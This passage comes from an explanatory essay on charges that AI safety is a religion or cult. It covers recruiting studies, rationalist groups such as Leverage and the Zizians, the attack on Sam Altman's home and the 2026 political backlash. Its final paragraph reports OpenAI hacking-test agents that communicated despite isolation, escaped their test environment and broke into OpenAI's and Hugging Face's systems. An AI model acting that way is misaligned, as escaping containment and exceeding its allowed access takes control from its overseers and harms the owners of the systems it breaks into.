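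The figures probably overstate somewhat how persuasive the arguments were. People who agree to an hour-long interview may be unusually curious, and may be polite to the interviewer afterwards. A "lasting effect" might mean only that someone thought about the subject more often. Gates was also less likely to ask about working on alignment when a researcher had already rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 is too high an estimate for the whole group.

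#### Which texts researchers liked

Later that year Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, tested which introductions to AI safety such people found compelling. They picked researchers at random from the authors at three leading conferences in 2021 and showed essays and recorded talks to 28 who agreed to take part. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a rough order of preference.

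| Place | Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More Is Different for AI* | A machine learning professor at Berkeley |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Vael Gates |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Samuel Bowman, who studies language models at New York University |
| 4 | *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI |
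| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell |
| 6 | *Current Work in AI Alignment* | Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI |
| 7 | *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy |

Texts by machine learning researchers mostly ranked higher than texts from inside the movement. The two lowest-ranked texts came from staff of the movement's largest funder, and Gates and Burns remarked that effective altruists liked the bottom three. The researchers preferred technical writing and complained when they found a text too philosophical.

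The division has exceptions, though. Christiano came sixth even though he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that companies later used for chatbots. Gates, a recruiter for the field, came second with a talk about what AI researchers had said in the interviews. The subject and style of a text may have mattered more than its author's job.

This was a small pilot study with 28 participants, and several of the texts scored nearly the same, so a few different opinions could have changed the order. Gates and Burns had chosen mostly short texts that they expected to suit the audience, so even the least popular ones may have done better than a typical forum post would have. They measured approval immediately after reading, which doesn't show whether anyone would change their research. The comparison also included Gates's own talk, a possible conflict of interest.

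The result supports Edwards's complaint about an alternate universe, since the community's favourite introductions were not the ones outsiders found most convincing. It fits less well with the idea that belief in the danger depends on the movement's scriptures, because the researchers liked texts by people in their own field who shared at least part of the concern. They may also have been deferring to fellow researchers, as people at a retreat defer to one another.

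#### When the framing puts people off

Many researchers already work on making AI safe without thinking about extinction. "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes this point with a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The review found a great deal of work on practical problems, such as systems that fail when someone slightly alters an image, or models whose decisions nobody can explain. Much of this work extends the safety engineering that people have long done for other technologies.

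"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that the field is only about the end of the world, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures they would otherwise support. For instance, an engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly might oppose a sensible testing rule because people who warn of extinction support it.

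The review shows that plenty of safety work doesn't depend on existential risk, but it can't show how many people the existential risk framing has put off, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers and did not survey researchers. They also define safety broadly, including work on reliability and explanation that Silva and Oduro, in their study of race and AI safety, put in a separate category. A critic who wants to describe AI safety as a sect will prefer the narrower definition.

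A broader framing also has a drawback for people who think extinction is likely. If a recruiter tells researchers that AI safety is about altered images, more of them may join, but few may work on preventing extinction. Recruiters would then be doing what Gleiberman criticised, using image recognition instead of malaria nets to attract people.

### How much of this is proselytising?

Someone who had run recruitment for a sorority told Hawking's readers that much of what disturbed him was standard practice. Community organisers use scripted conversations and contact databases, give new members leadership roles, and measure success by how many people join. The recruiter thought effective altruists were using well-tried methods badly. The table compares the main features of AI safety recruiting with those of religious missions and ordinary recruiting.

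| Feature | Does it resemble proselytising? | Do academic or political recruiters do it? | Could members dissent and leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reading list | Yes, especially with free books by the movement's own authors | Yes. Most university courses have one. | Yes, but facilitators sometimes passed over objections. |
| Counting committed members | Yes. Many missions count converts. | Yes. Parties and unions count theirs. | Yes, but organisers had little reason to keep doubters. |
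| Moral urgency | Yes | Yes. Climate and anti-war campaigns rely on it. | Yes, though some students felt they could not half-join. |
| Private jargon | Slightly | Yes. Every discipline has some. | Yes, but it made newcomers reluctant to argue. |
| Money | Not much. Missions more often ask converts to give. | Partly. Graduate schools pay students, but student clubs rarely pay their leaders. | Yes, at the price of a grant or salary |
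| Social life tied to work | Yes | Partly. Political campaigns and start-ups are similar. | Yes, but leaving could cost them friends. |

A reading list is harmless when the teacher can answer questions about it. A philosophy professor who assigns one-sided texts, for example, will usually reward a student who finds a flaw in them. In the groups Hawking and Banerjee described, the teacher might be a second-year student who had joined a few months earlier and had nobody to ask. More experienced teachers would help, as would assigning the best critics of the arguments for AI risk.

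Urgency does more damage to a group's thinking. If a recruiter believes everyone may die within ten years, a week spent on a student's doubts seems wasted. MacAskill likewise noted that someone who expects the end soon sees a person who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful". Political campaigners feel the same urgency just before an election, but theirs ends on a known date.

AI safety recruiting differs most from ordinary student clubs in its use of money. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the job more seriously. He suggested paying only students who needed it, or about $15 an hour. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of getting involved, had received internships, a full university scholarship, a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study in Oxford. Investment banks and technology companies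 also offer talented students large sums, but they do not usually ask them to adopt a view about the future of humanity. Even without being asked, a teenager whose education depends on people with such a view has a reason to agree with them.

The funders could answer that they were paying for people's time to do work nobody else would fund, as the foundation's spokesman Mike Levine did when he compared AI risk to pandemics before Covid. That is a good reason to pay researchers but a weaker one to pay a student to run a club, particularly if most organisers came from wealthy families, as Banerjee believed.

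All these groups allowed people to leave. Banerjee stepped down, published his reasons on the movement's own forum, received a thoughtful reply from one of its founders, and planned to keep seeing his friends from the club. A high-control group would have punished him or told his friends to avoid him. Mukobi told Tiku that he understood why some people thought the movement was cultish, and the Global Challenges Project told visitors to its website, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims".

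But leaving becomes harder as people get more involved. Banerjee was a student with a degree to finish and no career in the field to lose. Someone who has moved to Berkeley for a safety job, lives with colleagues and relies on the same few donors for a salary would risk much more by deciding that the danger was exaggerated.

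## The rationalist community and the abusive groups that came out of it

Someone who moves to Berkeley for a job in AI safety may find that their colleagues, housemates and friends all belong to the rationalist community. The community has its own founding texts, vocabulary and yearly ceremony. Critics who call AI safety a religion often have these in mind, while those who call it a cult usually point to a few small groups on the community's edges that seriously harmed people.

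### Texts, rituals and houses

The founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. They teach readers to notice their own biases and to hold beliefs as probabilities that change with the evidence. Many people came to them through his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word online novel in which Harry refuses to take the world of wizards on faith. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through the novel.

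In The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), Cade Metz describes Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that has become the community's headquarters, as a temple. It has five buildings, stained-glass windows and a locked door marked "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". Every Tuesday at 6:30 p.m. people meet there to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". The company that runs Lighthaven is called Lightcone, after a physics term that rationalists use for all the future events a person can still influence.

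Rationalists hold a ceremony called the Secular Solstice each December. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical essay, traces it to 2011, when the web developer Raymond Arnold invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment lit with oil lamps and plasma balls. They sang about the first winter campfires and about technology, then put out the last candle and sat together in the dark. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people attended the Berkeley version, which had a live band and a choir of twenty-eight. The chandeliers went out one by one, and at the darkest point Arnold told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent.

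Arnold has called himself a "village priest", so it is fair for outsiders to notice the likeness to religion. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told Metz that religion is text, story and ritual, and that all of these apply to the rationalists. Many football clubs would also meet that definition, but the solstice is about death and the fate of humanity, which makes it closer to religion than a football song is, at least in function.

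Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, went further and told Metz that the group would not need to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult. His reasons were the billions of dollars at stake and the effect one group's eccentric vision could have on everyone else. Those are good reasons to watch the group closely, but they concern its influence on the world rather than its control over its members.

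### The quarrel over Metz's report

Eight days after the report appeared, Zack Davis, a longtime member who has often criticised the community, questioned Metz on the record. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* (2025), Davis objects to the phrase "near-religious concerns about A.I." and asks why Metz did not simply write "concerns". He also objects to the audio commentary, in which Metz spoke of an argument based on faith.

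Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to one that could destroy humanity, so the belief requires a leap. Davis agreed that nobody knows how, but said an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. He pointed to METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

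Davis makes the stronger argument here. If extrapolating a trend is faith, so is Metz's expectation that the trend may stop, and the word doesn't distinguish the two sides. Davis also asked how Hinton fits into a story about rationalists spreading a religious concern, since Hinton did not get his fears from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz replied that many of Hinton's students disagree with Hinton, which is true but doesn't explain where Hinton's view came from.

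In an email to Metz later that month, Davis asked why Yudkowsky had built a movement when Kurzweil, whose promises of immortality look much more like religion, had not. He answered that the Sequences made sense to people already fluent in science and technology, who read them as a literal description of the world and put AI in the same category as an asteroid strike. This plausibly explains the essays' appeal, but engineers can also be persuaded by a mistake written in their own technical language.

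On 2 October 2025, Metz met Davis, Jessica Taylor and Michael Vassar. Taylor is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which Vassar once ran under its earlier name. Metz asked where the analogy with religion fails. Taylor compared the rationalists with the Mormons, who also have beliefs about space and the future. In her view rationalists, unlike Mormons, try to defend those beliefs from generally accepted scientific premises. Davis similarly said that anyone can open the text and check whether it appeals to experiments or to revelation.

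They also conceded some points. Davis agreed that a group arguing over the meaning of its canonical text resembles a religion. Taylor said the Sequences contain mystical passages, including one on the "virtue of the Void", that nobody would put in a textbook. Davis then said Vassar had wanted to create saner people "rather than the doomsday cult it turned into". Metz asked him three times why it had become one. Davis said the phrase needed a lot of qualifiers and that he still believed in the basic case for AI risk.

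Critics will be tempted to quote the remark without its qualifiers. But it matters that people who know the community well, and think badly of much of it, still find the central argument convincing. If they believed it only because of social pressure, one might expect their belief to have faded along with their respect for the group. This isn't conclusive, because habits of thought can outlast membership.

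### A warning from 2007

In his December 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly, drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting. He compared this to a house in summer, which warms up again if someone switches off the air conditioner, however nice the house is. In his view, a noble cause is no protection, because the problem comes from ordinary human psychology. He also advised treating cultishness as a matter of degree, like the amount of energy an engine wastes, instead of asking whether or not a group is a cult.

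This is sensible, and more useful than most of what outsiders have written on the subject. It did not prevent the groups described below, all of which drew people from circles where the Sequences were common reading. It may have prevented others, but there is no way to know how many would have formed without it.

The rationalist community's writing about cults may have done little, partly because it asks people to watch their own thinking. Someone who is afraid of a supervisor or owes the group rent needs another place to live and someone outside the group to complain to. Reading an essay on cults may even make people less careful, because they can feel sure they would recognise one.

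The community has also had a habit of treating certain ideas as "information hazards", meaning ideas that are dangerous to know. Some rationalists put the writings of Ziz LaSota, the apparent leader of the Zizians, in this category. Someone put up a website warning about her group before the Vermont shooting that made it famous. But people who are afraid to read a dangerous person's ideas will find it harder to explain to newcomers what is wrong with those ideas.

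### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study psychology and find large-scale ways to improve the world. Its staff lived and worked together for much of the following decade. Metz notes that the first international effective altruism summit took place in 2013 at Leverage's group house in Oakland.

Zoe Curzi, who worked at Leverage Research from 2017 to 2019, published an account of her time there in October 2021. She wrote that members believed they might be among the few people able to save the world, and that some spoke of Geoff Anders, the founder, as one of the greatest philosophers ever. Members practised "debugging", in which one person questioned another for hours to find and remove mental obstacles. The questioner could have power over the other person's job. In her part of the organisation, people came to think that rival groups had planted "demons"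 in their minds, and they held long sessions to remove them. Leverage broke up in its original form in 2019 and asked members to agree to limits on what they would disclose. Curzi described symptoms of trauma that lasted long after she left.

Anders responded with a public letter apologising to her. Other former members said their experience had been very different, and some had found the work valuable. Leverage consisted of several semi-independent teams, so both accounts could easily be true. People also dispute whether it was a rationalist group. It had close ties to the community, but many rationalists had regarded it with suspicion for years, and its own theories were about the human mind. Fear of AI was not central to what Curzi described.

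### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

A few days after Curzi's post, Jessica Taylor published a long post on LessWrong. She had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran the intense workshops mentioned in the last section. She argued that much of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

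Taylor described researchers who kept their work secret even from colleagues because they believed a good idea about AI could help end the world if it spread. She wrote that someone had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, for fear that open discussion might bring it closer. In 2017 she had a psychotic episode, during which she believed she was evil and had damaged the world with demonic powers. She knew of other people nearby who had also had breakdowns.

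In the 2025 conversation with Metz, according to Davis's transcript, she added that around 2016 and 2017 people talked as if they had to modify their own minds to carry out a special mission. She recalled one of two leading figures, though she was no longer sure which, telling her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. She said a person looking for something important to do could take all this in and then do things that would look very bad if the beliefs turned out to be false.

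Her original post drew hundreds of comments. Some people who had worked at MIRI or CFAR said her account did not match their experience. Scott Alexander replied that she had left out her association with a circle around Vassar, which he thought had more to do with the breakdowns than MIRI did. Vassar denied this. Alexander later added a note saying so, and reported that he and Vassar agreed there had been a cluster of related cases of psychosis around 2017 in one part of the social network.

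The causes remain unclear. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood whatever people believe, so a young community will have some cases. But hearing from respected colleagues that a stray thought might kill everyone cannot help a person in that state. Taylor's evidence of secrecy is the most relevant to the comparison with a cult. MIRI had a reason for secrecy, as a laboratory working on dangerous viruses would, but secrecy also deprives people of outsiders who might tell them they have gone wrong.

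### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after LaSota's nickname. LaSota is a transgender woman. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes her followers as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. The group developed around the Bay Area rationalists and then turned against them. They accused the community's organisations of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations to pay off someone who alleged sexual misconduct, and planning a "friendly" AI that would care only about humans, not animals. CFAR's director, Anna Salamon, has compared their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

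News organisations usually link the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were Zizians.

| Event | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Two members were awaiting trial in January 2026. |
| Shooting of Michelle Zajko's parents, Pennsylvania, later in 2022 | Both parents | Zajko, charged in June 2026 |
| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Lind, aged 82 | Another member |
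| Shootout with border agents, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian | Teresa Youngblut, who has pleaded not guilty to murder |

The prosecutions have moved slowly. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven members were in jail in three states in February 2026, and none of the cases had gone to trial. Prosecutors want the death penalty for Youngblut. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that Youngblut's case had a hearing in late September, its first in more than a year. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that when a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Zajko in her parents' killings, the authorities said they did not believe she had acted alone.

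Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont traffic stop. Law enforcement said agents pulled the car over for an immigration inspection because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports the defence's claim that the agents already knew the visa was valid, and decided more than half an hour into the stop to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling. According to court records, Youngblut then got out and fired without warning.

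Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the deaths, as Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, a Romanian report on her complaints of abuse in prison. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years. The charge dates from February 2025, when police arrested her, Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner found them living in box trucks in the Maryland woods. At a hearing on 12 November 2026 she asked to represent herself, and Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will.

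Some of the most recent court news comes from Andy Ngo, who is openly hostile to the group in his coverage. In *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, he reports that Maryland suspended its state case against LaSota in August and that Blank has been out on bond since February. He counts eight deaths, not six. In *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, he reports that on 24 November a judge refused to free LaSota before trial on the grounds that she was dangerous and might flee. LaSota says she has "done nothing wrong".

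The four people outside the Zizians who died in violence involving the group were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, none of whom was building AI. A tenancy dispute, a family tie and a traffic stop explain the choice of victims better than fear of AI does. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. LaSota's ideas may have made members readier to use violence in all three cases.

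### Lifton's criteria applied

The ratings below are rough. They assume Curzi's and Taylor's accounts are accurate, and the ratings for the Zizians are based partly on LaSota's writings and on what journalists and prosecutors have said.

| Lifton's criterion | Leverage | MIRI and CFAR | Zizians | Wider community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Strong. Job, home and friends overlapped. | Some. Colleagues kept secrets from each other. | Strong. Members lived together and some cut off their families. | Weak. Members read and publish their critics. |
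| Mystical manipulation | Some. Members hunted for "demons". | Weak | Some. LaSota claimed special insight into the two halves of the brain. | Weak. The solstice stirs emotion, but openly. |
| Demand for purity | Some. Members tried to remove mental flaws. | Some. People felt they had to remake their minds. | Strong. LaSota thought that very few people were truly good. | Weak |
| Cult of confession | Strong. Debugging exposed private thoughts to people with power. | Some. Workshops explored private motives. | Unclear | Weak |
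| Sacred science | Some. Members revered Anders's theories. | Some. Yudkowsky seemed indispensable. | Strong | Some. The Sequences are canonical, but people dispute them. |
| Loading the language | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Doctrine over person | Some. Distress could count as a fault to debug. | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
| Dispensing of existence | Weak | Weak | Strong, and literal if the murder charges are true | Weak |

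The wider community scores as high as the Zizians on only one of the eight criteria, jargon, which is the least informative of them. By Curzi's account, Leverage comes fairly close to a high-control group. MIRI and CFAR look more like overwrought workplaces with a frightening mission, which can still harm the people who work there.

The community does exert some control. Davis complained to Metz that LessWrong's moderators had just banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's sharpest commenters, for asking questions in a tone that the site's head read as sneering. Metz said that every day someone told him they refused to speak to him, and he called that "cult-like behavior". But many people avoid reporters they distrust, and Davis could publish his complaint about the moderators on LessWrong itself.

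### Brennan on why the groups formed

Ozy Brennan's article "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" appeared in Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan, a rationalist who criticised the TESCREAL idea, was master of ceremonies at the 2024 solstice and, Metz reports, warned there that if humanity fails "100 percent of the children will die". Drawing on interviews with other members, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of the groups are harmless, but the harmful ones include Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival.

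Brennan's main explanation is that the Sequences seem to promise more than anyone can deliver. They suggest that there is an art of thinking better, and that people who master it can fix their own lives and help decide the future of humanity. Readers arrive hoping for a trustworthy authority who will improve their minds and give them a part in the plan. Instead they find ordinary people who know some statistics and are getting by as best they can. Yudkowsky, in Brennan's view, has shown little interest in running a cult and has kept his distance from organising the community. That leaves an opening for anyone who claims to have the art these readers were looking for.

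The abusive groups differed from the others mostly in how their members lived. Members were isolated and often depended on the group for work, housing and friends. They also spent a great deal of time analysing each other's psychology. Groups with a practical task in the outside world did better, because they could see from the results when they were wrong. Believing that the fate of the world was at stake made these problems worse, because it is hard to justify taking a weekend off or quietly leaving the group if everyone may die.

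Brennan's explanation fits the three cases well, and it explains why most people who read the same essays came to no harm. Taylor made a similar point to Metz, saying that the world offers few serious missions to people who want one. But Brennan knew how each group had turned out before looking for what they had in common. Many start-ups also have young staff who live together and constantly talk about saving the world, and most don't become abusive. A proper test would identify isolated, psychologising groups in advance and count how many became abusive.

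The explanation also implies that the community bears some responsibility. If its founding essays attract people who want an authority to remake them, then those who run its events and houses can expect such people to come, and can prevent anyone from being another member's landlord, boss and therapist at the same time.

### How many people were involved

The Zizians probably never numbered much more than a dozen. Leverage had a few dozen members, and so did MIRI and CFAR together during the years Taylor described. Including the other groups Brennan counted, a generous estimate of the total is about 150 people, many of whom say they were fine.

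The size of the movement is harder to estimate. Scott Alexander's reader surveys have drawn more than 5,000 replies. If those readers are the movement, 150 people is 3 per cent of it, and the Zizians are about 0.2 per cent. If the movement is the roughly 500 people who attend the Berkeley solstice, the figures are 30 per cent and over 2 per cent. Neither denominator is obviously right, because the risk depends on how involved someone is. A 22-year-old who moves into a group house in Oakland might end up in a debugging session, but someone who reads a blog in Leeds will not.

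Even a good estimate of the ratio of abusive groups to the size of the rationalist community would leave out the groups nobody has written about. It would also need a comparison, and no one has counted how often harmful groups form elsewhere, for example among young people in other idealistic movements who share houses. We also couldn't tell from the ratio whether the community caused the harm or attracted people who were already likely to come to harm. A low ratio would not excuse the leaders who ignored complaints.

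### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and police soon arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to kill people.

The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. According to Abrams, he had a manifesto that described humanity's coming destruction and listed AI executives to kill. Unlike in the Zizians' case, the target ran an AI company and the stated motive was fear of extinction. As far as anyone has reported, no household or leader controlled him, so Lifton's criteria do not apply.

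Abrams argues that apocalyptic talk makes such attacks more likely. People who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer hold. The Islamic State used visions of the last days to create urgency, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly twenty years of bombings by citing the disaster he expected technology to cause. Abrams blames company leaders as much as campaigners, since Altman and Musk have both warned of catastrophe. He asks them to be open about the risks but to rely on facts rather than fear.

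Apocalyptic belief rarely leads any one person to violence. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40 per cent of Americans said that they were living in the end times. That would be around a hundred million adults, and almost none of them attack anybody. But when a message reaches millions, an attack requires only one listener to turn violent, and someone who is nearly certain that a company will kill his family can readily justify violence.

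The argument is bad even on its own terms, because killing one executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and would discredit everyone else who gives the same warning. Before the attack, PauseAI's rules required its volunteers to protest peacefully. Yudkowsky, who wants governments to enforce a ban on superintelligence by military force if necessary, had repeatedly said that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work.

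Advocates who believe everyone will almost certainly die have a particular duty to explain, each time they say so, how a state enforcing a treaty differs from a man with a petrol bomb. The difference is clear enough to most people, but a frightened reader who has just been told those odds may miss it. Abrams's advice to avoid "doomerism" is harder to follow for advocates who sincerely believe the danger is extreme. They can leave out the lurid details and say how uncertain they are, but they can't honestly call the danger small.

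## The cult charge in American politics and at Anthropic in 2026

For years the comparison between AI safety and religion mostly interested academics, bloggers and people in the technology industry. A Palantir executive and members of the Trump administration made it part of a national political argument in September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic. Journalists had meanwhile begun using the word "cult" for Anthropic itself.

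### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and called for a pause. NDTV reported in September that he left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

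Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his claim about what AI builders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their statements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic think, but weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because colleagues who work on the same problem have usually discussed the same arguments with each other.

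The warning was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar exits or collective statements since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, later put the figure at 170 million.

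Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Early in 2026 a majority of Americans came to oppose new data centres, and by September 77 per cent of people in one poll were worried about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

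Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, then resigned, saying that humanity might be running out of time. Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to pace their work.

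### "Doomsday cult" and "hoax"

Conservative writers were calling effective altruism a cult before Coxon resigned, as in Townhall's *The Left’s Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future*, and many more did so after his post. DataRepublican, who is hostile to the movement, describes how right-wing users on X asked whether the affair was a campaign, traced the funding of groups such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult" and says its members tend to vote for Democrats. Morris, quoted earlier, calls it a far-right cult. The two descriptions can't both be right, and each critic places the cult among their own opponents.

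The most prominent of the new critics was Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data and AI software company whose customers include the American military. In an interview that Fox News posted on 16 September, he said that effective altruism was the dominant culture of the AI companies. According to the transcript in Townhall (2026), he called it "really a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said that its prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality" and dated from the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing". In his view, Americans must choose between people obsessed with creating a "machine god" and people who want to use AI to create jobs.

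Sankar also wrote an essay for The Free Press, an American news site. According to a summary in The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, he argued that effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning, because Bankman-Fried had said he would give away his fortune to protect humanity.

These are two different accusations. In the interview, Sankar said that an ideology had "taken over the minds of our researchers", which implies that the researchers are sincere. Bankman-Fried is an example of someone who used noble language to hide fraud. Some effective altruists could be sincere and others dishonest, as Andreessen argued about AI safety advocates in 2023, but a critic needs separate evidence for each accusation. A cryptocurrency fraud is not evidence about whether anybody can control a superintelligence.

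President Trump made a third accusation in mid-September, when he called in to a technology conference in Los Angeles on the phone of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He told the audience that robots would not take over and that the whole thing was a hoax. On Truth Social he compared the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" to the claims of Russian interference in his election. People behind a hoax know that what they say is untrue, whereas members of a doomsday cult believe it. Coxon's equity and Hubinger's public criticism of his own employer are both evidence against a hoax.

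Trump treated the technology itself as real. On 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to International Business Times' *YouTuber Who Claims He Predicted Trump Assassination Attempt Now Warns of AI*. The Associated Press reported that he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls the same day.

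The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, also posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", according to The New Republic. The Economist leader in Hindustan Times quotes the Pentagon's pledge that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and says that the secretary of war calls the philosophy "defective altruism".

The slogan seemed unprompted to The New Republic, but the department had been fighting Anthropic for months. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) explains that Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", and the company sued. Undersecretary Emil Michael complained that one supplier wanted to insert "their policy preferences in the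 middle of an operation". That is a reasonable objection for a government to raise, but it has nothing to do with religion.

The Economist calls the cult charge "too crude", noting that effective altruists will debate almost anything and were unusually good at predicting how fast AI would improve. But it criticises them for treating ethics as a calculation that gives too little weight to keeping promises and looking after one's family.

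Amodei has also used religious language against other people. In an essay early in 2026 he warned readers against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". The blogger thezvi, who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this was an ad hominem attack, made partly to distance Amodei from critics who say the same about him. If that was his aim, it failed, since eight months later Sankar described Anthropic's culture as a doomsday cult.

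### Does the fear have a technical basis?

Sankar is right that the fear is older than the systems people now worry about. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky had only abstract arguments, because no program then could do anything very dangerous. But Sankar has the wrong people, since effective altruism barely existed at that point and the idea is much older than Yudkowsky. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

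A warning that comes before its evidence may still be correct. It should be judged by whether later evidence supports it, and some was available by the time Sankar spoke.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The next month Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication critical of effective altruism, put the number of signatories at over 1,200 and said they were "scared of what they've built".

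The letter makes it hard to claim that only people ignorant of the technology are worried. But it is testimony rather than experimental evidence, and someone could want AI to develop at a deliberate pace because of cyberattacks or unemployment. The signatories were also a minority, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November. Some of those who didn't sign may have been afraid to, and others presumably disagreed.

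The incident that preceded the letter is better evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they found a way to communicate, got out of their test environment, and broke into OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it.

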